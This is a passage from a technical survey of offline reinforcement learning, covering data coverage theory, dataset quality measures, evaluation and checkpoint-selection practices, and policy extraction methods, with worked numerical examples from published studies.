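The reward in Z would show which case holds, but the data don't include it. Uniform concentrability doesn't require the data to cover Z, because no policy can reach it. A learner can therefore distinguish the cases only by working out which states are special, which requires seeing the same intermediate state more than once. With a million intermediate states and a few hundred samples, this rarely happens.

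Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage, because data on unreachable states cause it. If the log contained only special states, the learner could estimate α directly from the outcomes. They also proved a version for logs collected by actual policies, where the amount of data needed grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the effective horizon.

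The result holds only when outcomes are random. In deterministic environments, uniform concentrability and a function class that contains the correct function are enough. In stochastic environments, the learner has to pool outcomes across states, as with the 1,000 similar gambles, but it can't tell from the data which states to group.

Stronger assumptions about the function class remove the obstacle. The standard one is Bellman completeness, which requires that if the current estimate is in the class, the expected Q-learning target is too. This is hard to guarantee because adding a single function to the class can break it.

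### What covering only the best policy leaves open

Bellman completeness is enough under uniform coverage, which is rare in practice. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that it is not enough when the data cover only the best policy.

Their example begins with a choice between two moves, u and v. One has an average reward higher by a small margin Δ and leads through one of many intermediate states to room B. The other leads to room A in the same way. Each room has three actions, x, y and z, but the log contains only z. The right action is z in room B and either x or y in room A, and the log has no information about which of those two is right.

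With the right actions, both rooms are equally valuable, so the best policy takes the slightly better first move and then chooses z. Its coefficient is at most 2. The learner has only four candidate value functions, one for each combination of better first move and right action in room A. But if it ends up in room A, it has to guess between x and y.

To avoid room A, the learner has to find out which first move leads there. It can do this by detecting the difference in rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or by recognising an intermediate state it has seen before, which takes about √S samples. To keep its average loss at or below ε, it needs at least about 1/ε times the smaller of these numbers. Both numbers can be arbitrarily large, even though the learner knows the value function almost exactly.

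Liu and colleagues therefore split the loss into an estimation error and a decision complexity, which measures how hard it is to choose a safe policy from the value functions that remain plausible. For each part, they identify three conditions that control it. For example, decisions become easier if the best action in every state beats the next best by a clear margin. Any condition on decisions can be combined with any condition on estimation, which gives nine learnable settings, seven of them new. The analysis also provides the first sample-size guarantee for conservative Q-learning with function approximation.

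Another way to make decisions easier is to penalise the policy for departing from a reference policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that, for one such penalty in one-step problems, covering the best policy is enough, whereas earlier proofs required coverage of all policies. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to problems with many steps. Under this penalty, the best policy keeps some probability on every action that the reference policy might take, so covering the best policy requires data on all those actions in the states it visits.

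### When chance widens the data

In a stochastic environment, the log can contain states that the behaviour policy would never reach if transitions were deterministic. Suppose a corridor forks and the behaviour policy always chooses left, but the agent slips and goes right one time in ten. A log of 1,000 episodes then includes about 100 visits to the right-hand room, which increases state coverage. Whether action coverage also increases depends on whether the log stores the action the policy chose or the one the environment executed.

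| At the fork | Log of chosen actions | Log of executed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,000 tries, 100 of which ended on the right | 900 tries, all ending on the left |
| Right | None | 100 tries, all ending on the right |
| Coefficient of a policy that always chooses right | Infinite | 9 |

The coefficient is 9 because a policy that always chooses right would also slip one time in ten, so it would execute right in 90 per cent of episodes, compared with 10 per cent in the data.

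The log of executed actions covers more, but it can easily mislead a learner. Suppose a path runs along a cliff for five steps, and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of slipping over the edge on each step. Reaching the end gives a reward of 1, so the path is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. In a log of executed actions, every step forward succeeded, because each fall is logged as a different action. Without discounting, Q-learning would value the path at 1 and prefer it to a safe route worth 0.9. The same optimism made random teleporters look like short cuts. A learner that knows the slip probability can correct for it by averaging the values of the executed actions, with a weight of 0.9 for stepping forward and 0.1 for falling.

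Sticky actions add even less coverage. The environment can only repeat the previous action, so an action that the behaviour policy never chooses will not appear in either kind of log. This fits the small effect of sticky actions in the tandem experiments.

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula that separates these sources of variety. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its possible outcomes:

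entropy of transitions = entropy of state-action pairs + average entropy of the outcome of each pair

The policy influences which state-action pairs occur, but the environment alone determines how random the outcome of each pair is. At the fork, the total entropy is 0.47 bits for both logs. All of it comes from the outcomes in the log of chosen actions, where the only action is "left", and from the pairs in the log of executed actions, where each action always has the same outcome. The second log therefore makes the behaviour policy look as if it had explored, although both logs describe the same 1,000 episodes.

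### Two measures for real datasets

In practice, nobody can calculate the concentrability coefficient of the best policy without already knowing that policy. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes two measures that need less information:

- **State-action coverage** is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. The reference is the full training history of an online agent, which the researchers assume to be the most varied data available.
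- **Trajectory quality** is the average return of the recorded episodes, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy found by online training scores 1.

The ten-step chain has 20 state-action pairs. If the reference dataset contains all of them, logs of 1,000 episodes score as follows on average:

| Correct moves in the data | Coefficient of the best policy | State-action coverage | Trajectory quality |
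|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,024 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

State-action coverage is almost the same for the logs with 50 and 90 per cent correct moves, although their coefficients differ by a factor of about 350. A pair that appears once counts as much as one that appears hundreds of times. One record is enough to learn a move's outcome in this deterministic chain, so the count is a fair guide, but it would be misleading if moves had random outcomes. The perfect log has the lowest state-action coverage because the measure also counts pairs that a good policy never needs.

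State-action coverage was derived for deterministic environments with a finite number of states, and it is uninformative when states are continuous. Two joint angles measured to many decimal places are almost never identical, so nearly every recorded state-action pair is distinct. A dataset of a robot trembling on the spot for a million steps therefore scores as high as one of a robot that walks, falls and recovers. The same happens in large games with persistent random effects, where screens rarely repeat.

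Rounding the measurements makes some state-action pairs repeat, but the measured coverage then depends on how coarse the rounding is. The one-legged Hopper robot has 11 numbers in its state and 3 in its action. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ cells, and a million transitions can occupy at most one in 100 million of them. Most of those cells describe postures the robot can never reach. Coverage should be measured against the reachable cells, but their number is unknown. The researchers suggest estimating entropy directly in continuous spaces, but ran only initial tests with continuous actions.

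Trajectory quality does not have this problem, since a return is a single number in any environment. But it is an average, so it does not show how returns vary between episodes. A log in which every episode earns half the expert's return has the same trajectory quality as one in which half the episodes are expert and the rest earn no more than random play. Only the second log contains examples of the behaviour the agent needs to learn.

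## How dataset size and variety affect the test score

To learn how a dataset's coverage and trajectory quality affect an agent's performance, researchers train agents on datasets of different sizes and kinds and run them in the live environment. The way they measure the score can determine which method looks best.

### Episodes and training runs

*An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the DQN Replay Dataset, uses a typical protocol for Atari games. At regular intervals during training, the agent plays the live game for 125,000 decisions with sticky actions on. Scores are averaged over five training runs per game, each with its own dataset and starting weights, so the average reflects variation in both. An episode can last up to 27,000 decisions, so an evaluation in a long game may contain fewer than five complete episodes.

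In a deterministic game with one starting state, a single episode would give the exact score of any policy that always picks the same action in the same state. Random starts or transitions can make the score vary between episodes, so a short test can rank two agents wrongly. Suppose agent A completes a level in 60 per cent of episodes and agent B in 50 per cent. If each plays 10 episodes, B completes more levels than A 25 per cent of the time, and they tie 16 per cent of the time. With 100 episodes each, B still completes more levels about 7 per cent of the time.

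More episodes do not remove the differences between training runs. If the true scores of the runs have standard deviation σ_run, and the returns within a run have standard deviation σ_ep, the average over m runs of n episodes each has variance

σ_run²/m + σ_ep²/(mn)

Suppose the standard deviation of the score is 15 between runs (σ_run) and 40 between episodes within a run (σ_ep). Playing 40 episodes in each of 5 runs then gives a standard error of 7.3, while playing 10 episodes in each of 20 runs gives 4.4, although both use 200 episodes. With only five runs, the standard error cannot fall below 6.7, however many episodes each agent plays.

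Studies also scale their scores differently. On D4RL, 100 is an expert's score. In the DQN Replay study, 100 per cent is the score of the fully trained online agent that made the data, and 0 is the score of random play. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) sets 1 at the average return of the recorded episodes, so an agent trained on a poor dataset can score 1 while playing poorly.

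### The best checkpoint or the last one

Researchers who evaluate an agent throughout training can report either its last score or its best. Suppose the agent's true score stays at 100 and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The last score averages 100, but the best of 200 scores averages about 127, because choosing the highest score favours evaluations with large positive errors.

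The best score can also hide a decline. An agent that reaches 120 halfway through training and ends at 60 has a best score of 120, but someone without access to the environment would not know when to stop. The DQN Replay study reports best scores, and its offline agents got worse after enough training. The researchers acknowledge that they used online evaluation to decide when to stop, and that a truly offline method would have to decide from the data.

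Omi and colleagues report the last checkpoint's average score over 100 episodes instead. But they trained up to 200 versions of each algorithm on each dataset, with different settings such as the learning rate or the strength of pessimism, and used online scores to pick out the good ones. This raises the same objection, since an offline learner is not supposed to know which settings work in the live environment.

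Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, calculated how much this matters. They took published results for many settings of each algorithm and worked out the expected best score if a user could try only a few of the trained policies, picked at random. For the Hopper robot, the results were:

| Policies tried online | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning |
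|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 4 | 2,179 | 2,161 |
| 8 | 2,179 | 2,391 |
| 30 | 2,179 | 2,832 |

Behaviour cloning stops improving after three policies are tested because it had only three settings to try. A user who can test at most four policies would do better with behaviour cloning, although conservative Q-learning is 30 per cent ahead when only the best results are compared.

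Even this calculation assumes that one trial reveals a policy's true score. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, dropped that assumption and counted the budget in single episodes. They used a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among several options, to choose among eight trained policies. On one Hopper dataset, more trials at first made the choice worse, because some policies, which they call distractors, had a lower average return than the good policies but a higher maximum.

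Suppose one policy always earns 100, while seven others each earn 120 or 40 with equal chance, averaging 80. An algorithm chooses the policy with the highest average return in the dataset. If the dataset has one episode from the steady policy and one from a variable policy, the algorithm has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the worse policy. With one episode from each of the eight, that chance rises to 99 per cent, because only one of the seven variable policies has to earn 120. With ten episodes from each, it is still about a third.

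Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers state the number of online episodes used for tuning and keep the same range of settings for every dataset. No algorithm they tested did well on all nine of their datasets. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more across settings than across random seeds for 92 per cent of the algorithm and dataset pairs they tested, so running one badly chosen setting with many seeds measures that setting precisely but can misjudge the algorithm. The choice of datasets also affected their rankings. When they picked 10 of their 57 continuous-control datasets at random, the algorithm that ranked first overall lost first place about a quarter of the time.

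### The DQN Replay results

The DQN Replay Dataset contains five training runs for each of 60 Atari games. Each run has 200 million frames, or about 50 million transitions. It starts with nearly random play and ends with the fully trained agent, so it includes the mistakes of many successive policies.

The researchers trained several offline agents on this log without any pessimism or policy constraint. Two of them need explaining. QR-DQN estimates 200 points of the distribution of possible returns for each action, and picks the action with the highest average. Random Ensemble Mixture (REM), the paper's new method, keeps 200 value estimates Q₁, …, Q₂₀₀ for each action and gives them new random weights αₖ, which add up to 1, for every batch of training data. The mixture

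Q(s, a) = Σₖ αₖQₖ(s, a)

must then match its own target, r + γ max Σₖ αₖQₖ(s′, ·). Every weighted average of the estimates therefore has to be consistent from one state to the next. The researchers compare the effect to dropout, a method that makes a network more robust by randomly switching off parts of it during training.

The table shows each agent's median score over the 60 games, where 100 per cent is the score of the online agent that generated the data. The number in brackets is the number of games in which the offline agent outscored the online agent.

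| Offline agent | Same number of updates as the online agent | Five times as many updates |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, original optimiser | 74.4% (10) | 83.4% (17) |
| Deep Q-network, Adam optimiser | 104.6% (39) | 111.9% (41) |
| QR-DQN | 115.0% (44) | 118.9% (45) |
| REM | 103.7% (35) | 123.8% (49) |

The best offline agents beat the best policy in their data, although nothing kept them close to the recorded actions. In preliminary tests on five games, taking a random mixture of the estimates did much better than taking their minimum, a common form of pessimism.

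Both sides of the comparison use best scores, so the inflation from picking the highest-scoring evaluation mostly cancels. The best score in the longer runs comes from 1,000 evaluations instead of 200, which slightly favours the offline agents in the last column.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of the network's weights, had a larger effect. The online agent used the older optimiser, so the only fair comparison of offline and online learning is the first row, where both agents used the same algorithm and optimiser. There, the offline agent did worse in 50 of 60 games after the same number of updates. Ostrovski and colleagues found that switching to Adam improved both the active and the passive agent but did not shrink the gap between them. The DQN Replay results show that a good algorithm can learn more from a large log than the agent that recorded it, but not that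 learning offline is as effective as learning online.

### Less data and earlier data

To test the effect of dataset size in five games, the researchers trained QR-DQN and REM on a random sample of whole episodes from each log. Random sampling keeps the mixture of early and late play the same.

| Share of the log | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 million | At or above the online agent on most games |
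| 10% | 5 million | Still comparable with the online agent on most games |
| 1% | 500,000 | Scores collapse, and the training error grows without limit |

Scores generally rose with the amount of data. Removing the first 90 per cent of the dataset, which left 5 million transitions, lowered scores little compared with removing the next nine per cent, which left 500,000. The test does not show where between these two sizes scores collapsed, and five games are too few to tell whether the point is the same in all games.

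In a second test, the agents trained only on the first 20 million frames of each log. This is also 5 million transitions, but from a period when the online agent was still weak. On most of the 60 games, both offline agents beat the best policy the online agent had reached by then. That policy was much worse than the fully trained one, so it was easier to beat than the baseline in the sampling test. The two tests therefore don't show whether early, varied data are as useful as the same amount drawn from the whole run.

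The researchers also asked why Fujimoto and colleagues had seen standard algorithms fail offline on simulated robots. They recorded a million transitions from a complete training run, with a lot of noise added to the actions, and used them to train DDPG and the newer TD3 offline. DDPG again did badly, but TD3 clearly beat the agent that had collected the data and performed about as well as the constrained method of Fujimoto and colleagues. At least some of the earlier failure therefore came from the choice of algorithm.

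### Why the tandem agents failed on similar data

In the tandem experiments, by contrast, the passive agents failed on most Atari games. Ostrovski and colleagues attributed the difference to dataset size, because their buffer held one million transitions while the DQN Replay agents could sample from a whole training run.

The collapse at 1 per cent of the log supports this, because that is 500,000 transitions, the same order of magnitude as the tandem buffer. A larger buffer also helped the passive agent somewhat, which is further support.

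However, the passive agent in the tandem experiments also trains on data from a whole run, one window at a time. Each window holds recent play from similar policies, which mostly choose the same actions. By the time the network starts to misestimate the value of a rarely chosen action, the buffer has long since dropped the early episodes in which the active agent tried it. In the DQN Replay study, every update can draw on both early and late play. A random 10 per cent sample has only five times as many transitions as the tandem buffer, but it includes every stage of training.

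Variety therefore probably explains much of the difference. The DQN Replay study cites another result that supports this, in which standard algorithms failed on Atari data from a single partly trained policy. A million varied transitions were enough for TD3, which is also evidence that size isn't the only cause, although controlling a simulated robot from a dozen or so measurements is a much smaller problem than playing an Atari game.

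Two further differences may make the conflict look larger than it is. The tandem results show the passive agent's score falling during training, while reporting only the best checkpoint hides such a fall. Many of the successful offline agents also used better algorithms. Ostrovski and colleagues tried QR-DQN as the passive learner, and it did much better in some games but worse in others, so changing the algorithm alone does not close the gap. No experiment has trained the same agent on two logs of equal size, one from many stages of training and one from a narrow window, with everything else held fixed.

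### Which algorithms need quality and which need coverage

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* compared kinds of data more systematically. The researchers took six small environments and trained an online agent in each, then built five kinds of dataset:

- random play
- play by the trained expert
- a mixture of 80 per cent random and 20 per cent expert data
- play by the expert with one action in five chosen at random
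- the full history of the online agent's training

They repeated this five times, giving 150 datasets, and ran nine algorithms five times on each. They also measured the trajectory quality and state-action coverage of every dataset.

Behaviour cloning improved as trajectory quality rose and was competitive with the best offline methods when quality was high. The Q-network family (deep Q-networks, QR-DQN and REM) needed high coverage to do well. Methods that keep the policy near the data, including conservative Q-learning, did well if either measure was high or both were moderate, and had the best average results. Their lead over the Q-network family was largest on data with low coverage and high quality.

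Two more algorithms learned the value of the recorded behaviour, with no maximum over actions in the target, but chose the highest-valued action when they played. Like the tandem agents trained without that maximum, they also had trouble with low coverage.

The full training history combined fairly high quality with fairly high coverage, and most algorithms did well on it. This helps explain the success of unconstrained agents on the DQN Replay Dataset, another full training history. It also suggests that how algorithms rank on one kind of dataset is weak evidence of how they would rank on another.

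The evidence has limits. All six environments are deterministic, so the results may not carry over to games with sticky actions. The study reports the best policy found during training. The groups come from the pattern of scores across datasets, not from an experiment that changed one measure while holding the other constant.

Results on much smaller Atari datasets suggest the same conclusion. Omi and colleagues used Minari's generation code, which records trained policies, to collect 100,000 states per game, one five-hundredth the size of a DQN Replay log. Behaviour cloning on the best recorded episodes ranked first, followed by plain behaviour cloning and then conservative Q-learning. Behaviour cloning did poorly on the DQN Replay Dataset, however, because it copied weak early play as well as good play.

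### Exploring without a task

If coverage is what standard algorithms need, researchers can collect data for coverage from the start. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, did this with a procedure they call ExORL:

1. **Collect.** An agent explores a simulated robot for a million steps without any reward from the task. Eight methods encourage exploration in different ways, for example by rewarding the agent for reaching states that it predicts badly, and a ninth simply acts at random.
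2. **Relabel.** The researchers choose a task, such as walking, and use its reward function to calculate the reward for every recorded transition.
3. **Learn.** An offline algorithm trains on the labelled data.

The comparison covered behaviour cloning, three offline methods and plain TD3, which has no protection against unseen actions. Each trained policy played 10 episodes, and each result is an average over 10 seeds. On the exploratory data, TD3 usually beat all three offline methods, including TD3+BC, which adds Fujimoto and Gu's cloning term to TD3. When the data came from an agent that had trained on the task itself, TD3+BC was the strongest.

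The cloning term causes the reversal by keeping the policy close to exploratory actions, which serve no particular task, and this limits how well the policy performs. TD3 can choose other actions because the data contain enough alternatives to correct its value estimates.

Exploratory data also work for several tasks. On a two-legged walker, Yarats and colleagues compared exploratory data with the training history of an agent that had learned only to stand. TD3 scored 106 per cent higher with the exploratory data, averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping. With the standing data, it did well only at standing.

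When exploratory data replaced a quarter of the task-specific data, with the dataset kept at a million transitions, TD3 did almost as well on new tasks as with exploratory data alone. On the original task, a relatively small share of exploratory data was enough for TD3 to match TD3+BC. A small share of self-generated data helped the tandem agents in a similar way, but the exploratory data here did not come from the learner, so the whole procedure can stay offline after collection.

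However, covering more states helps little if they are not useful for the task. On a robot arm that had to reach a target, random play produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods. Those methods pushed the arm out of its workspace into positions that earn little reward, while random play kept the hand near its starting point. Exploration also found too few high-reward states for a two-legged "cheetah" to run well. State-action coverage would not show either problem, because it also counts useless states.

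### More data in recent studies

Yarats and colleagues also varied the amount of exploratory data from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. Every algorithm improved with more data, but on the running task the gains began to level off by 10 million transitions, when the agent was still not running as well as possible.

For some methods the gains stop much earlier. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2025) trained behaviour cloning on subsets of D4RL data and found that performance gradually levelled off beyond about 10,000 samples, although the full datasets hold hundreds of thousands or millions. Once a network can reproduce the recorded behaviour, more examples of it add little. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) found that, on industrial logs, conservative Q-learning improved as the training set grew, while TD3+BC and the method of Fujimoto, Meger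 and Precup stayed about the same. Part of that evidence is an estimate of each policy's value learned from data, which is weaker evidence than a score from the live warehouse.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested the largest datasets, from one million to one billion transitions. The researchers chose four very hard tasks from OGBench, including moving eight cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. To isolate the effect of size, they made the other conditions as favourable as they could. The agents observed the state directly instead of images, the data came from scripted policies with broad coverage, and test goals that might lie outside the data were removed.

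None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions. All of them failed completely on the eight-cube task, and on other tasks their success rates often levelled off far below 100 per cent. Networks up to 35 times larger (591 million parameters) helped on some tasks, but not enough.

Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks for the failure. They test this on a combination lock, a line of states with two actions each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data cover every state and action evenly, so poor coverage cannot explain a failure. A standard Q-learning target uses the reward from one step and then an estimate, so with 4,096 states the value of the goal has to pass through 4,096 successive estimates to reach the start. A target that adds up the rewards of the next 64 steps before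 using an estimate needs only 64. If each estimate adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error is about 41 with the one-step target and 0.64 with the 64-step target.

In the experiment, both versions matched their targets about equally well, but the one-step version was much further from the correct values, and its error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and smaller learning rates made little or no difference.

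On the robot tasks, longer targets let the same network make better use of more data. Splitting the policy in two, with one part choosing an intermediate goal and the other reaching it, helped on tasks where longer targets did not. A method that does both was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master them. A drawback of longer targets is that they rely on the recorded actions being nearly optimal over each short stretch.

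Large offline datasets can still be useful. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes a single offline Q-learning policy, with up to 80 million parameters, for 40 Atari games. It scored above the human level, although the play in its data averaged only 51 per cent of that level. But the benefit of more data depends on the test tasks. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents given more transitions from the same simulated warehouse tasks improved on those tasks but levelled off on tasks held out of training.

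Dataset size is also of little help in choosing a method. Omi and colleagues trained a model to predict the best algorithms from a dataset's features. The most informative features were the source of the data, such as a human or a scripted controller, and the average episode length, while dataset size contributed relatively little.

### Which of these environments are stochastic

Most of the evidence on dataset size and variety comes from environments with deterministic transitions, although their starting states often vary.

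| Study | Environments | Random transitions | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Atari games | Sticky actions at 25% | 500,000 to 50 million transitions |
| Ostrovski and colleagues | Mainly Atari games | Only in a side test | Buffers of 1 million and larger |
| *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Six small environments | None | 100,000 or 2 million, depending on the environment |
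| Yarats and colleagues | Simulated robots | None | 100,000 to 10 million |
| Park and colleagues | Simulated robots and mazes | None | 1 million to 1 billion |

OGBench includes random environments, the teleporter mazes and Powderworld, but none of the four tasks in the billion-transition study uses them. In theory, randomness should increase the data an agent needs, because the agent has to average over outcomes. The DQN Replay study shows that 5 million transitions can be enough under sticky actions. It has no matching test without sticky actions, so it cannot show how much of that data was needed because of the randomness.

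## States the agent first meets at test time

A wide dataset reduces the number of unfamiliar states an agent meets in the live environment, but no dataset can record every state of a large environment. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, list three ways an agent can end up outside the recorded region. The trained policy may take an unrecorded action that leads there. Chance may put the agent there, through an unusual starting state or a random transition such as a sticky action. Or something outside the task, such as wind or a person pushing a robot, may disturb the agent.

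The policy is trained only on states in the dataset, so its action in an unseen state depends on how its network extrapolates. As in behaviour cloning, a poor action can take the agent further from the data, where its next action may be worse.

### How drift grows with the length of an episode

Suppose a robot should follow a recorded path, and d is its distance from that path. On the path, small errors in the policy push the robot 0.01 away at each step. Off the path, the errors grow with distance and add another 10 per cent of d, so

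d ← 1.1d + 0.01

After 10 steps the robot is 0.16 from the path, and after 50 steps it is 11.6 away. If the small errors had simply added up, the distance after 50 steps would be 0.5. If the policy instead steered back by 10 per cent of the distance at each step, the robot would stay within 0.1 of the path.

Episode length also affects the chance that drift begins at all. If each step has a fixed probability p of taking the agent outside the recorded region, the chance that it leaves within H steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ:

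| Chance per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |

The simulated walking tasks in D4RL last up to 1,000 steps, so even a policy that reaches a state outside the dataset only once every 1,000 steps on average would do so in most full-length episodes.

The damage depends on how long the agent stays outside the states covered by the dataset. If it leaves them with probability p per step and returns with probability q per step, it spends a share p/(p + q) of a long episode outside. With p at 1 per cent, that share is about 2 per cent when q is 50 per cent and 9 per cent when q is 10 per cent. If the agent never returns, it spends most of a long episode outside.

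### Three errors of a trained policy

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked whether offline agents fail because of poor value estimates, poor policy extraction, or poor actions in the states they meet at test time. To study the last of these, they measured how far a policy's actions are from the best ones:

error = average of (π(s) − π\*(s))²

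Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s and π\*(s) is the best action. Since nobody knows the best action exactly, they used strong expert policies in its place. They averaged the error over three sets of states:

| Error | States |
|---|---|
| Training error | Recorded states that the policy trained on |
| Validation error | Recorded states from the 5% of trajectories held out of training |
| Evaluation error | States that the policy itself reaches in the live environment |

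The training and validation states come from the same source, so a difference between the errors on them shows ordinary overfitting. Only the evaluation error is measured on the states that determine the score.

Park and colleagues then trained implicit Q-learning agents offline on six tasks: two mazes for a four-legged robot, a kitchen with a robot arm, and three tasks for a robot hand (turning a pen, hammering a nail and opening a door). They then let the agents continue learning online for another 1 to 1.5 million steps. An agent's own experience is ideal for correcting its mistakes, so the errors that shrink during this phase are the ones that had room to improve.

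In many of the tasks, the evaluation error fell while the training and validation errors stayed flat. The evaluation error also predicted the agent's score better than the other two. Park and colleagues concluded that the policies current methods learn may already be about as good as those methods can make them on recorded states, and that the score often depends on how well the policy generalises to the states the agent reaches at test time.

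Park and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are only indirect measures of performance. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or right (+1), and the expert always goes left. A policy that always goes right performs perfectly but has a squared error of 4, while one that drives straight into the obstacle (0) has an error of 1. The errors are also less reliable if the stand-in expert is not good enough. The paper still found a strong correlation between evaluation error and score, and suggests that future work could compare the values of the actions instead.

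The online test also has weaknesses that the paper does not list. An error can stay flat and still be large. The online phase trains both the value function and the policy, so a falling evaluation error does not show which of the two was at fault in the new states. The evaluation states also change as the agent improves, and a better policy may spend more time in states where good actions are easy to find.

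A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids these problems because it uses behaviour cloning, which has no value function. Park and colleagues trained two clones on the same maze data and changed only how the robot's position was described. One clone received the usual two coordinates. For the other, they replaced each coordinate with 32 numbers that change smoothly as the robot passes 32 evenly spaced points. Both descriptions contain the same information, and the two clones had nearly identical errors on the training data and on held-out data from the log. But the clone with the longer description had a lower evaluation error and a much better score.

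### Why weighted cloning stays within recorded actions

The same study compared ways of turning a value function into a policy. The researchers kept the value function fixed and swapped only this last step. Weighted cloning is the step that implicit Q-learning uses, with a weight of exp(α(Q(s, a) − V(s))) on each recorded action. The alternative is a gradient method close to that of Fujimoto and Gu, which maximises

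E[Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a | s)]

where μ(s) is the policy's average action. A large α makes weighted cloning rely more on the values but makes the gradient method rely more on cloning.

Suppose the permitted actions run from −1 to 1, the log contains −0.5 and 0.5 equally often in some state, and the learned value of each action equals the action itself. Weighted cloning outputs a weighted average of the two logged actions, which is 0.45 with α = 3 and cannot exceed 0.5 for any value of α. If the policy has a fixed standard deviation of 1, the gradient method settles at 1/α, so α = 1.25 gives an action of 0.8, outside the logged range. This is an improvement if the learned values are right, but if the true value peaks at 0.5 and then falls, the gradient method overshoots and weighted cloning is safer.

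Park and colleagues give two further reasons why weighted cloning does worse. First, a few transitions with large weights can dominate training, since one with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 with a weight of e². The policy then effectively learns from a small dataset and overfits. Second, the weights are always positive, so training can raise the probability of every recorded action, including the bad ones. When each state appears only once, a large enough network can memorise every state-action pair and end up the same as an ordinary clone.

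To compare the methods, Park and colleagues separately varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy, in 15,488 training runs. They also tested a method that samples several actions from a behaviour clone and takes the one with the highest value. The table gives results for value functions trained with implicit Q-learning, averaged over all combinations of data sizes. Scales differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

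| Task | Weighted cloning | Gradient method | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Maze, fixed task | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm, from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The gradient method matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value method. Its advantage was largest on exploratory data, where the recorded actions serve no particular task and a blend of them is rarely useful. With weighted cloning, adding data for the value function alone was never the main way to improve the score, which suggests that the policy did not fully use the values. In the maze with any goal, the gradient method with α = 1 did very well with only 100,000 transitions.

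The extraction method often mattered more than the value method. The exception was the maze with a fixed task, where the agent has to learn values for long routes from sparse rewards. All of these tasks have continuous actions, so the result may not carry over to Atari games, where an agent can compare the values of all its actions directly and needs no separate extraction step.

Gradients can also be useless when the policy chooses something other than a physical movement. In the billion-transition study, Park and colleagues trained a policy to choose intermediate goal states. Some of those states describe buttons that are either pressed or not, so a small change toward higher value is meaningless. They therefore sampled candidate goals and chose the one with the highest value. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) treats the gradient method and sampling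 as the two standard forms of policy extraction.

### Near-expert data or noisier, wider data

If unfamiliar states are the problem, a dataset that includes more states should help even if its actions are worse. Park and colleagues tested this in the 2024 study by collecting data with expert policies and adding different amounts of noise to their actions. They trained implicit Q-learning agents on a maze task and the pen-turning task.

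Scores generally rose as the data became noisier and covered more states, even though the recorded actions were further from optimal. This is plausibly because noise pushes the expert off its usual path, so the data include examples of it recovering, which data from a noiseless expert lack. The agent also needs to tell the useful actions from the noise. With little data in the maze, weighted cloning could not make full use of the value function, while the gradient method still improved as the value function got better.

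Park and colleagues recommend prioritising wide coverage over near-perfect actions, particularly around the states that the best policy is likely to visit. The location of the coverage matters because the exploring robot arms in the ExORL study covered many states that were useless for the task. Adding noise to an expert's actions to widen coverage must also stop helping at some point, since an expert with enough noise would no longer reach the goal.

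### Nudging actions along the value gradient

Collecting new data is often impossible. Another option is to improve the policy's actions during evaluation, using the value function that offline training has already produced. The simplest version, on-the-fly policy extraction, adds one line of code. The policy proposes an action a, and the agent adjusts it before acting:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s, a)

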